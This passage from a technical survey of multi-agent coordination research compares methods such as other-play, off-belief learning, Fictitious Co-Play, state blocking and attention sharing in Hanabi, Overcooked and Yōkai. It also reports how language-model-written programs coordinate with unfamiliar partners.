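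High-entropy training is also much faster. In the 2025 experiments, one two-player run took a little over 40 hours on a single graphics processor, while training off-belief agents up to level 6 took more than 240 hours. Off-belief learning needs a simulator that can set up invented mid-game positions, so an agent can't learn this way from ordinary play alone.

### Results outside Hanabi

Making agents more random can prevent them from learning a good policy that depends on a reliable partner. The high-entropy paper shows this with another version of the cat-and-dog game. If the penalty for removing the wall is 3 points, the best policy that avoids a private code earns 7, and high-entropy agents find it. If the penalty is 8, the same policy earns 2, which is still better than the 1 point for quitting. But when α is large enough to stop the players using the light as a code, Bob acts so randomly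 during training that he sometimes guesses wrong even after seeing the animal, so Alice prefers to quit.

Yōkai seems to have the same problem on a larger scale. Its self-play and cross-play scores meet only when α is so high that agents hardly learn to play. Here are the scores that Chirra and colleagues list for the nine-card game with perfect memory. The first four rows come from Ruhdorfer and colleagues' experiments.

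| Method | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Programs written by GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 |

Other-play has the highest cross-play average of the three training methods, but its lead over high-entropy training could be due to chance. Off-belief learning is clearly behind both, although its results in Hanabi are close to perfect.

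The reason may be that hints in Yōkai don't have to be true. A random player would place hint cards without regard to the colours underneath, so a level-1 agent can't learn a card's colour from a hint and has to rely on the cards it has looked at itself. Higher levels then have much less to build on than in Hanabi, where even a random player's hints are true. This explanation is untested, but the programs' scores show that agents playing Yōkai don't have to score much worse with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones.

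In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues tested other-play with the two recipe ingredients as the symmetry.

| Layout | Ordinary cross-play | Other-play self-play | Other-play cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 149 | 47 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 162 | 62 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | 122 | 4 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | 121 | −9 |
| Test-Time Simple | −81 | 121 | −3 |
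| Test-Time Wide | −30 | 175 | −11 |

Cross-play scores are higher with other-play in all six layouts, but they remain far below self-play scores. In four layouts they are close to zero, so even the biggest improvement, from −81 to −3 in Test-Time Simple, may mainly reflect fewer wrong soups served by agents that haven't trained together.

The self-play scores suggest that the agents still use private codes. In the Test-Time layouts, where each pair has to invent a signal for the recipe, other-play pairs score 121 and 175 with their own partners. These pairs probably use signals tied to places, which swapping the ingredients' labels doesn't affect.

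Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief agents to learn to use the button and so do well in the Grounded Coordination layouts, but to struggle in the Test-Time layouts. They didn't test either prediction.

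## Does practice with many partners teach an agent to read a stranger?

Other-play, off-belief learning and high-entropy training all need every player to train the same way, which nobody can arrange for a human stranger. Ad hoc teamwork, in which the designer controls only one agent, suits such partners better. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes the version that Stone and colleagues posed in 2010, in which the designer knows the pool of possible teammates, which may be infinite, but not which of them the agent will meet.

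### Choosing from a list of types

A known pool makes exact inference possible. The agent keeps a list of types, each of which is a complete policy that the teammate might be following. As inverse planning does with subtasks, it multiplies each type's prior by the probability that the type would have taken each action seen so far, then rescales:

P(type | actions) ∝ P(type) × Π P(action at t | situation at t, type)

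In an invented example, a cook thinks its teammate is equally likely to be a "supplier" or a "server". The supplier goes for an onion on 80% of its trips and for a plate on the rest, while the server goes for an onion on 40% of its trips.

| Onion trips in a row | Supplier before rescaling | Server before rescaling | Belief in "supplier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
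| 2 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.256 | 0.032 | 0.89 |

After three onion trips, the cook can leave the onions to its teammate and look after the plates.

Type inference can also decode a convention, as long as the convention is on the list. For example, between the two Hanabi runs that use the red hint in opposite ways, a red hint meant to get a card played is nine times as likely to come from run A as from run B. Once a player learns that two red hints were meant this way, it can go from even odds to being about 99% sure that its partner comes from run A.

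The winner of a 2018 Hanabi competition used this kind of updating. According to Canaan and colleagues, it combined a search over future moves with neural-network models of several known agents, and tracked which one its partner most resembled. It averaged 13.28 points with a mixed group of unfamiliar partners and 20.57 with copies of itself. The runner-up, which Canaan and colleagues entered, followed a fixed list of rules without modeling its partner and averaged 12.85 with the mixed group. The winner's search and inference together therefore added less than half a point.

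### A teammate who isn't on the list

The cook's teammate might instead do both jobs, which makes it neither a supplier nor a server. It carries three onions to the pot, fetches a plate, serves the soup and starts again. Each onion trip doubles the odds in favour of "supplier" and each plate trip divides them by three, so every full round multiplies them by about 2.7. After four rounds, the cook is 98% sure that its teammate is a supplier. When the teammate has brought three more onions, the cook gives it a 20% chance of fetching a plate next, but the teammate is certain to fetch one. The cook fetches a plate too, and both head for the same soup.

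Watching for longer only makes the cook more confident. Rescaling compares the types on the list only with one another, so one of them can approach certainty even if all of them are wrong. Checking how well the winning type fits the evidence might not help, because a real supplier would make about 13 onion trips in 16 and this teammate made 12. The order of the trips shows that the teammate isn't a supplier, but neither type on the list predicts a particular order.

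### When the partner reacts to the agent

In most games, nobody can write down a complete policy for every possible partner. Canaan and colleagues instead described a Hanabi partner by how often it gave a hint when a token was available and how much it knew about the colour and rank of the cards it played. They divided each measure into 20 parts, making a grid of 400 cells, and used an evolutionary search to find a good rule-based player for as many cells as possible. Each of three searches filled about 310 cells.

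The researchers found each player's best-scoring partner from the same pool. They then built a "meta-agent" that estimated which cell its partner belonged to and copied the best match for that cell. The meta-agent could carry information about a partner from one game to the next.

| Version of the meta-agent | Average score with the pool used to build it |
|---|---|
| Knows the partner's true cell | 12.99 |
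| Ignores the partner and uses the best all-round strategy | 12.25 |
| Estimates the partner's cell during play | 10.37 |

Knowing the partner's type raised the score by about 0.7 points, but trying to infer it lowered the score by nearly two. The version that knew the true cells did almost as well with players from the other two searches, so the response table did not cause the loss.

Canaan and colleagues examined one of the adaptive agents and found that its estimates of how much partners knew about the cards they played were off by 0.27 on average, more than five times the width of a cell (0.05). They suspect this is because they had measured every player in self-play, where its hints come from a copy of itself. How much a player knows when it plays a card depends partly on the hints it has received, and here the meta-agent was giving them. The estimates also tended to be too low, as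 they would be if the meta-agent's hints suited its partners less well than their own did.

Full type inference avoids this mistake because it estimates how likely each action was in the situation where it happened, including whatever the agent had done to cause that situation. A simple average over a partner's moves discards that information.

### Learned encoders

A learned encoder is a network that compresses the agent's history of observations and actions into a short list of numbers describing the teammate. The agent's policy takes these numbers as an extra input. Nobody has to list the possible types of teammate, and the encoder can use anything the agent can see, such as positions, carried objects or the choice of hint. But the encoder learns which of these cues matter from its training partners, so it can learn to rely on habits that a stranger doesn't share.

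*JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for ad hoc teamwork, compares two agents of this kind, LIAM and MeLIBA, with an ordinary recurrent agent. LIAM trains its encoder to capture hidden information about the teammate. MeLIBA uses meta-learning, training across many teammates so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The researchers trained all three agents with two different populations of partners and tested them with unfamiliar teammates, including hand-written programs, other learned agents and, in some games, imitations of people. They divided each score by the best known score with that teammate so that agents weren't penalized for having weak teammates.

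The encoders made little difference in Level-Based Foraging. Both did much worse than the ordinary agent in a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. But MeLIBA did much better than the ordinary agent in two Overcooked kitchens, and LIAM also beat it in Cramped Room.

The researchers attribute this to roles. In a kitchen, an agent should respond very differently to a partner who carries onions than to one who serves, so a summary of the partner is useful. They suggest that elsewhere a recurrent agent already learns what it needs about its partner, as Mon-Williams and colleagues found, and that the encoder's extra training goal interferes. This explanation is plausible, but two kitchens are too few to confirm it. It also fits poorly with the Hanabi result, because the meaning of a Hanabi hint depends heavily on who gives it.

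The library's other main comparison was between methods of producing training partners. With equal training budgets and careful tuning, no method was best everywhere. The three strongest included CoMeDi, which uses mixed-play to discourage handshakes, and Fictitious Co-Play, one of the oldest and simplest methods.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seeds. They saved three copies of each agent, one before training, one when it reached half its final score, and one at the end. The copies varied in their conventions because of the seeds and in skill because of when they were saved. A new agent then trained with all 96 copies, whose policies were fixed, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

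The researchers also trained a version with only the finished copies as partners, to see how much the less skilled copies mattered. The table shows average deliveries per game across the five standard kitchens.

| Test partner | Trained with all copies | Trained with finished copies only |
|---|---|---|
| Human-proxy bot | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

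Both versions practiced with fully trained partners from 32 separate training runs, so the difference comes from practice with less skilled ones. An untrained partner acts more or less at random, so an agent that still delivers 8.6 soups with one must be doing most of the cooking itself, which doesn't require much reading of its partner.

Fictitious Co-Play does badly when a team has to share hidden information. In Gessler and colleagues' OvercookedV2 tests, its agents averaged between 1 and 46 points in cross-play, depending on the layout, while ordinary self-play agents scored at least 145 with their own partners. The training population probably contained many private codes for the recipe, and a signal is useless to an agent that can't tell which code its partner uses. Cross-play also pairs two agents that learned to adapt to others, so perhaps neither takes the lead in signalling.

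### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained each agent only with a copy of itself but kept changing the kitchen. Their generator takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, places the pots, ingredients, plates and delivery points at random, and checks that the cooks can still make soup. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. The researchers excluded the five standard kitchens from training to use them as a test.

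A smaller game shows why this might help with strangers. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and score when they stand on different green squares. If the squares never move, a self-play pair can adopt a rule such as "red goes up and blue goes down", which fails when a partner has learned the opposite. Changing the squares and starting positions every time makes a rule tied to particular places much less useful. Agents trained this way scored 0.93 with strangers on a fixed version of the game they had never seen, where a perfectly adaptable agent would score about 0.96.

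Changing the environment doesn't remove every arbitrary choice, though. When the researchers added a second pair of squares that also earned the reward, there were four equally good solutions instead of two, and the score with strangers fell to 0.40. That still beat Fictitious Co-Play (0.25) and ordinary self-play (0.08). The corresponding drop on unfamiliar grids was also more than half, from 0.97 to 0.45, although Jha and colleagues call it "slight".

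In Overcooked, agents trained on many kitchen layouts had higher average cross-play scores on the five standard layouts than agents trained on those five. On 100 new layouts, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T both scored zero. E3T is a self-play method in which the training partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict the partner's actions.

The researchers also mapped where the agents went in Counter Circuit. One self-play agent always circled clockwise and another counterclockwise, and they struggled to work together. The agent trained across kitchens moved more freely, used both pots and could work with either self-play agent.

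Kang and colleagues got weaker results when they trained agents with the same method to compare it with their own. Fictitious Co-Play had higher cross-play scores than these agents in four of the five kitchens. They list five "procedural environments" based on the standard layouts. If that means five fixed kitchens, their agents had far less variety to learn from than Jha and colleagues' did. If it means five sets of walls with movable equipment, the two results conflict.

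### Varying both

Jha and colleagues also tried to combine varied kitchens with varied partners by making the training partner act at random half the time. The average cross-play score on the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suspect the combination needs larger networks and longer training. Random actions are also a poor substitute for partners with different habits, because an agent can't learn anything about a partner from them.

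*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports success with a different design, Cross-Environment Co-Play. The researchers first trained several self-play agents, each across many kitchens. They saved early, middle and late copies of six of these agents, then trained a new agent with the copies as partners, again across many kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, and its cross-play scores dropped when the researchers removed this prediction task.

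The six partners still had their own conventions, even though they had trained in so many kitchens. In one corner of Coordination Ring, for instance, some carried an onion clockwise and others counterclockwise. In a foraging game where both players must go to the same one of two goals, conventions also hurt agents trained only on varied environments. With unfamiliar partners and goal positions, these agents scored about half as much as agents trained with Cross-Environment Co-Play.

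The partners in this population differed less from one another than CoMeDi's partners did. On a measure of how differently agents act in the same situation, they averaged 0.30 over the standard kitchens, compared with 0.43 for CoMeDi's. The new agent still outscored CoMeDi's, even though CoMeDi's had trained on the test kitchens and the new agent hadn't. Part of the advantage may come from the amount of training. The new agent and each of its six partners trained for three billion steps, whereas varying only the kitchen requires training just one agent for that long.

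### Blocking part of the game

Kang and colleagues' method, State-Blocked Coordination, produces varied partners without changing the kitchen. It works as follows:

1. The program picks a state from earlier play, such as one where a cook is standing in the upper corridor.
2. A partner trains to cook while avoiding that state. It knows which state to avoid, and it loses more reward the closer the game comes to it.
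3. The main agent trains with ordinary rewards. Half the time its partner is a copy of itself, and half the time it is one of these restricted partners, but nobody tells it which state the partner is avoiding.
4. The program repeats this with other states. Over time, it picks a state less often if blocking it makes the task much harder.

A partner that has to stay out of the upper corridor takes the other route, so the main agent gets practice with both. In the last step, the program picks a state to block with probability proportional to exp(−β × loss), where the loss is how much blocking that state lowers the expected reward. β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so all states are equally likely at first. Without this rule, the program would sometimes block something essential, such as picking up a plate, and produce partners that can hardly cook.

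The table shows average cross-play scores from Kang and colleagues' experiments.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Varied kitchens | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 251 | 493 |

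State blocking has the highest score everywhere except Asymmetric Advantages, where ordinary self-play already does very well with strangers. Its agents are also better cooks in general. In Counter Circuit, they average 246 points with copies of themselves, compared with 158 for ordinary self-play. Their average there still drops by 78 points with strangers, whereas Fictitious Co-Play agents do about equally well with strangers and copies. Kang and colleagues tuned their method's main settings separately for each kitchen, which may have given it some advantage.

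State blocking scores an average of 279 over the five kitchens, but only 126 without the restricted partners. Like E3T, the method also trains the agent to predict its partner's next action, and without that training the average falls to 226. The researchers call the loss in Counter Circuit minor, but in Coordination Ring the score dropped from 316 to 193, with large differences between runs.

### Tests with people

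| Method | Participants | Kitchens | Team scores | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 114 | 5 | Highest average of the methods tested | People preferred it to every baseline |
| Varied kitchens | 80 | 2 | Above Fictitious Co-Play, below E3T | Better ratings than E3T |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | 73 | 2 | Highest of six methods | Most adaptable and least frustrating |
| State blocking | 40 | 5 | Highest of seven methods in every kitchen | Best rating for teamwork |

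These results suggest that varied practice makes agents better partners for people, but they don't show which of the two 2026 methods is better, because neither study compared its method with the other's.

Good partners for people also seem to share some habits. Strouse and colleagues found that their agent used both pots almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. In Jha and colleagues' study, the agents trained on varied kitchens had the fewest collisions with people, and in Kang and colleagues' study, the state-blocked agents had the fewest per delivery. Jha and colleagues think their agents learned to avoid collisions as a general norm, which may explain why people liked working with them even though E3T scored higher. An agent can avoid collisions by watching where its partner is, without working out what the partner intends.

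State-blocked agents also accepted more of the items people passed to them, 2.2 per game compared with 0.6 for ordinary self-play agents. In one recorded game, a person put an ingredient on the counter. The self-play agent bumped into the person and kept working alone, whereas the state-blocked agent picked up the ingredient and then delivered the soup.

### Better reading or less to read?

Cross-Environment Co-Play provides the best evidence that varied practice teaches an agent to read its partner. From the agent's internal state, a simple classifier could identify whether its partner was a copy from early, middle or late in training, and the classifier's accuracy rose as the game went on. The method didn't work on an agent trained only on varied kitchens. In games with people, those the same classifier placed in the late group reported the most Overcooked experience on average, although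 the relationship was loose.

The agent's behaviour also changed with its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring scene, the agent is holding an onion, the upper pot needs one more onion and the nearer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, presumably because the partner will bring the last onion. With a less skilled partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot, so that at least one soup gets cooked. The researchers compared the agent's choices in many scenes that had each occurred with partners at all three skill levels. In all five kitchens, the choices depended more on the partner's skill level than they did when the researchers shuffled the skill labels.

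Since the scene is the same each time, the difference must come from something the agent remembers. It may remember how its partner behaved, or only how long the game has lasted, because a weak partner takes longer to reach the same scene. Either way, the agent has learned about skill, as Mon-Williams and colleagues' cooks did. The researchers say that the agent's internal state captures "broad skill level" and not what a particular partner intends to do.

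Memory also mattered for the agents that Jha and colleagues trained on varied environments. In the game with the green squares, agents without memory never earned a positive score, although they could see the whole grid. Memory would most obviously help an agent track how its partner has been moving. But the agents without memory failed to learn the task at all, so some other problem with training may explain their scores.

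State-blocked agents seem to need much less information about their partners. They averaged 957 points with strangers in the task where four agents must reach four different goals, close to the 982 they scored with copies of themselves. Their networks had no memory in this task, so they couldn't learn anything about a partner's habits and had to react to where everyone was at that moment.

Fictitious Co-Play averaged 236 points on the same task, about what a team would score without coordinating. The team gets 10 points per step for covering all four goals, but only 5, 2 or 1 for covering three, two or one. If each agent headed for a random goal, and agents that chose the same goal kept blocking each other, the team would average about 223 points.

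In the kitchens, state-blocked agents have a memory, but the part of the network that predicts the partner's next action receives only the current state. It must therefore make the same prediction for every partner in the same scene. That prediction can help an agent respond to a carried plate, but it can't reflect a particular partner's preference for going clockwise.

Some of the benefit of varied practice may be unrelated to reading partners. *JaxAHT* trained a separate specialist for most of its test teammates and found that agents trained with varied partners sometimes outscored the specialist, even though they had never trained with that teammate. The paper credits the variety, which may have taught the agents skills that are hard to learn with one difficult partner. However, the specialists also trained for only 10 million steps, compared with at least 30 million for the others.

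None of these experiments shows an agent learning to decode a stranger's private signals. In the original Overcooked, an agent can do well by watching the pots and staying out of the way. OvercookedV2 would be a harder test because its recipes are hidden, but neither 2026 paper reports results for it.

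## Can strangers settle on a shared cue while they play?

When two strangers trained with other-play must pick the same card from five equally good ones without speaking, they match one time in five. Other-play removes their private favourites but gives them no other way to choose the same card. When no option stands out as the 0.9 lever did, strangers have to find something to agree on after play has begun.

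Benintendi and colleagues turned this problem into the Card Alignment Game. Two agents spend seven steps pointing at cards, without seeing each other point, and then each privately picks one. They score 1 if they pick the same card and 0 otherwise. Other-play here shuffles positions as well as colours for each agent, so "take the one on the left" works no better than "take the red one".

### Following a partner's gaze

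Two people at that table would probably glance at a card, notice where the other was looking, and end up on the same one. Benintendi and colleagues' method, MATE, gives agents a rough equivalent. Each agent's network produces an attention map, a grid of numbers for how much weight the network gives to each part of the scene. MATE adds the following to other-play:

1. At every step, each agent receives its partner's attention map from the step before, as an extra layer in the image it sees.
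2. Since the two agents see the cards in different orders and colours, the program translates the map into the receiver's version of the scene.
3. An object detector, needed only in training, marks the things that matter to the task, such as the cards. The program adds up how much of each agent's attention falls on each object.
4. Training penalises an agent when its attention differs from where its partner is about to look.

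The penalty for one agent at one step is

−Σ q(e) log p(e)

Here p(e) is the share of the agent's attention on object e, and q(e) represents the partner's current and future focus on e. An object that the partner will next focus on in δ steps gets a weight of 0.9^δ, and the program rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the partner is looking at card 4 now and will turn to card 2 in three steps, the weights are 1 and 0.73, or 0.58 and 0.42 after rescaling. The penalty disappears only if both agents keep all their attention on the same object.

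MATE agents scored 0.872 with their training partners and 0.823 with strangers, where chance is 0.2. Ordinary self-play agents scored perfectly with their own partners but no better than chance with strangers. Other-play agents scored at chance with everyone. Agents given high-entropy training, which works well in Hanabi, did not beat chance with strangers at any setting the researchers tried. An earlier method by Lee and colleagues (2021), which rewards agents for attending to the same place, also produced agents that scored perfectly with their own partners and at chance with strangers.

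Benintendi and colleagues then removed each part of MATE in turn. Without other-play, the agents went back to private favourites, scoring perfectly in self-play and at chance in cross-play. Without the partner's map, they did no better than other-play agents. Without the penalty that ties attention to objects, they still exchanged maps but scored at chance, so a visible signal wasn't enough by itself.

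The comparison with the other methods is less informative. The players exchange nothing but the maps in this game, so an agent without them cannot find out which card its partner prefers. A fairer comparison would use other-play agents that can see each other point. They might still do worse, because pointing picks out one card, while a map shows how a player's attention is divided among the cards. Suppose Alice gives 60% of her attention to card 2 and 40% to card 4, while Bob gives them 10% and 90%. With the maps, both can tell that card 4 gets more of their combined attention. If they saw only Alice pointing to card 2 and Bob pointing to card 4, they might keep swapping cards.

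In Level-Based Foraging, agents can also take cues from a partner's movement. Benintendi and colleagues used a grid with eight apples, each of which two agents must load together, and gave the agents only 50 steps. Everyone sees the whole grid, so an agent could infer the chosen apple from its partner's first few steps, but by then it may have walked the wrong way. MATE agents scored 0.446 with strangers, compared with 0.229 for ordinary self-play agents. Some of the improvement is better foraging, since MATE agents also scored higher than ordinary agents in self-play, 0.460 to 0.356.

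The results from OvercookedV2 are weaker. In Demo Cook Simple, MATE averaged 132.2 points in cross-play, compared with 125.3 for high-entropy training and 116.8 for other-play, but the uncertainty in the last two averages is large enough that MATE's lead could be chance. An agent receives only the part of its partner's map within its own field of view, which keeps the map from revealing the recipe. In one recorded moment, the informed cook returns to the pot with an ingredient, which is already a grounded cue, and the map only makes it easier for the other cook to notice.

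MATE also needs a partner that exposes its attention map. An agent from another laboratory might not have one, or its training might not have tied the map to objects. An eye tracker might provide a substitute for human partners, but Benintendi and colleagues tested only artificial ones.

### Cues that resemble what they mean

Strangers can coordinate without watching each other's gaze if a cue suggests its own meaning. A shopper who doesn't speak the local language can wave a red hat to ask for strawberries rather than blueberries. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain what most learned agents lack. An ordinary network treats actions as numbered outputs and receives no information that output 3 shows a red card and output 4 a blue one, so it can learn to use red for blueberries as easily as for strawberries.

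Their test was a game called hint-guess. Two players each hold five cards, and both can see both hands. Each card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. The hinter also knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one of its own cards, and the guesser has to name the target. The researchers built a network that takes the features of a possible action and of the cards on the table as input. It compares these features to score the action, then repeats this for every other action.

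| Agents | With training partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Other-play | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Action features, all runs | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Action features, runs that match similar cards | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Action features, runs that match dissimilar cards | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Training the new network still left one arbitrary choice. Some runs learned to hint with the card most like the target, and others with the card least like it. Agents from the same group scored much higher together than the 0.28 expected from random play, but agents from different groups scored close to zero.

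The agents that matched similar cards also worked out some hints by elimination. Suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C, the guesser holds 1B and 2A, and the hinter shows 3C. The 3C shares nothing with either of the guesser's cards, but the hinter would have shown 1B if 1B had been the target, so the target must be 2A. These agents got such cases right every time.

Ma and colleagues had ten students play 150 games as hinters, then gave the same hints to other students and to the agents. The students guessed correctly 75% of the time and the similarity-matching agents 77%, although the agents had never seen human play. The researchers had to choose the similarity-matching group themselves, because self-play alone would have produced, in many runs, a partner that took people's hints to mean the opposite.

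### What language models find natural

Language models already associate a red hat with strawberries. Hayler and colleagues found that models scored as well as people in the game hint-guess when they chose each move directly. But when the models had to write a program to play the game, the programs relied on alphabetical order or card positions and scored poorly.

Hayler and colleagues ran nine small coordination games with models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, the two they tested most widely as players, failed often in seven of the nine. Many of these failures came from treating an arbitrary code as the obvious one. In the cat-and-dog game, some programs paired "cat, dog" with "on, off", so a lit lamp meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so an unlit lamp meant cat. Alphabetical order isn't a reliable guide either, because a German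 description would put *Hund* before *Katze*.

The researchers also told the models that they were playing with an identical copy of themselves. This should have helped if a model had a stable idea of the natural code. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise, it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave its partner no information.

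Extra cues can make coordination harder because players may follow different ones. In another game, one lever paid slightly more than the others, and a different lever had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models matching problems that researchers had earlier given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the instructions asked players to coordinate, a mixed group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family agreed with one another much more often. Longer reasoning didn't help. One model often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, although the researchers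 had shuffled it.

Hayler and colleagues' remedy was a short set of principles that all designers could put in their agents' instructions. One is to avoid any signal that the agent could replace with an equivalent one. With these instructions, models in the cat-and-dog game consistently removed the wall and took the safe 5 points. But the instructions made models do worse in games where players had time to establish a code together, because the models kept choosing the safe option. Hayler and colleagues point out that off-belief learning has the same weakness. An agent that interprets every past move as random can't learn that its partner has been using the light consistently for the last ten rounds.

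### Programs that work out a code

Newer models do far better, even though the models in Chirra and colleagues' study could test their programs only in self-play. Each run started in a fresh workspace with differently worded instructions, so that programs couldn't match just because they came from the same prompt. The table gives each method's average score when its programs or agents play with those from other runs of the same method.

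| Game | Ordinary self-play | Other-play | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | 4 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −9 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | −81 | −3 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | −30 | −11 | 120 | 177 | 218 |
| Yōkai, nine cards, perfect memory | 1.6 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |

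The Test-Time layouts matter most here, because the two cooks have to establish a code during the game. In one GPT-6 Astra program for Test-Time Simple, the informed cook handles this as follows:

1. It places a marker on a counter, starting with the arrangement its own code suggests for the recipe.
2. It watches which ingredient its partner puts in the empty pot, and records that ingredient as the effect of the marker.
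3. The next time it needs a recipe, it prefers a marker that has already produced the right ingredient. Failing that, it tries an untested marker before one that has produced the wrong ingredient.
4. If the pot stays empty for 32 steps, it assumes that its partner doesn't recognise the marker and tries another.
5. If its partner starts responding to a familiar marker differently, it discards everything it has learned and starts again.

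The same program's other cook also adapts, by learning how long its partner usually takes to change the marker after a delivery. If the marker changes much later than usual, when food is already in the pot, the cook treats the change as a correction rather than a new order. It then revises its reading of the marker and can put the unwanted dish aside instead of serving it. Neither cook needs to know its partner's code in advance.

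Another GPT-6 Astra program keeps a probability for each way the partner might read the markers. When the partner starts a dish, the program multiplies the probability of every reading that predicted that ingredient by 0.98 and of every reading that predicted the other ingredient by 0.02. One dish shifts the odds between a reading that predicted correctly and one that didn't by a factor of 49. Before each update, the program mixes 15% of its starting probabilities back in, so it can recover if the partner starts reading the markers differently.

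A Claude Fable 5.1 program for Test-Time Wide can stop relying on signals. If the cook has food ready but has never received a signal it can use, it puts an empty plate on a shared counter. The partner, who can see the recipe, can fill the plate with the right dish and pass it back. The empty plate is a grounded cue that replaces the code the pair never established, since anyone who knows the kitchen can see what the plate is for.

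The models had some help in thinking of such fallbacks, since they had to keep a log of their experiments. In one run on Test-Time Simple, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several imitation strangers to test its program against. Some couldn't read the program's two-marker signal, so Claude added a rule to switch signals when the pot stayed empty or the wrong ingredient went in. It then checked that a partner working at half speed wouldn't trigger the switch by accident. One imitation stranger, which signalled by the number of markers, was still incompatible with the program.

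Ruhdorfer and colleagues explain that in Yōkai, unused hint cards are worth the most points, so players gain by ending the game early but lose almost everything if the colours aren't yet grouped. Ordinary self-play agents won 92% of the games they ended early with their training partners and 50% of those they ended early with strangers. A player can learn a lot from how its partner moves cards. If the partner has looked at two cards and then puts one beside the other, the cards are probably the same colour.

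One GPT-6 Astra program uses this inference to plan its moves and to choose which cards to look at. But it doesn't end the game until more direct evidence has established every colour, so misreading a move does much less harm. In the version where players must remember the cards themselves, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 points when playing with programs from other runs, and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 6.5. Ruhdorfer and colleagues' human players averaged 5.7, though that figure comes from only five people and 25 games.

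### Negotiation or shared habits?

Chirra and colleagues take the high scores in the Test-Time layouts as evidence that the programs adapt to each other during play. The code shows that the programs can adapt, but the scores don't establish how often they need to. In Test-Time Simple, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 174 points with themselves and 172 with one another. A wrong dish costs 20 points, so the gap is equivalent to about one extra wrong dish every ten games. Strangers who had to learn a shared cue from scratch would probably make more mistakes than that, unless they corrected nearly all their misunderstandings before serving.

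They may instead start with much the same code, because the programs described above tend to use the counters in an orderly way, and two runs of one model could easily both use the top counter to mean the first recipe. Test-Time Wide looks more like a real negotiation between strangers. Claude Opus 5's programs scored 209 points when paired with themselves but only 120 with one another, so adaptation repaired only part of the mismatch. A direct test would reverse one program's starting code and measure how quickly the pair recovered.

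If programs share starting codes, the codes most likely come from the text their models learned from. Wolski and colleagues found that other-play agents coordinated just as well across different implementations, but those networks were all trained from scratch. Separate runs of one language model start with everything the model learned from its training text.

Chirra and colleagues tested whether the models remembered the benchmark. They asked the models to explain what makes each of the six OvercookedV2 layouts hard and how to deal with it, and had another model mark the answers from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Astra scored 0, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.35 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.56. None could reproduce a layout exactly. GPT-6 Astra's programs still beat every trained method on all six layouts.

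The researchers also designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, which no model could have seen.

| Method | Block Grid, self-play | Block Grid, cross-play | Pipeline Cook, self-play | Pipeline Cook, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 90 | 31 | 80 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 | 69 | 77 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 | 66 | 81 | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 | 64 | 80 | 75 |

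These results make it unlikely that the models were reciting known solutions. They don't rule out more general shared habits, such as reading from top to bottom or numbering from zero, which would also work in a new kitchen. Programs written by different companies' models also cooperated well, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 did best, but those models probably learned from much of the same text. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge may help, and note that people also rely on it with strangers.

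Shared knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Hayler and colleagues' experiments had plenty of it and still disagreed about what a lit lamp meant. Skill evidently matters too, since the small GPT-5.6 Luna, a current model, averaged only 8 points in cross-play on Test-Time Simple.

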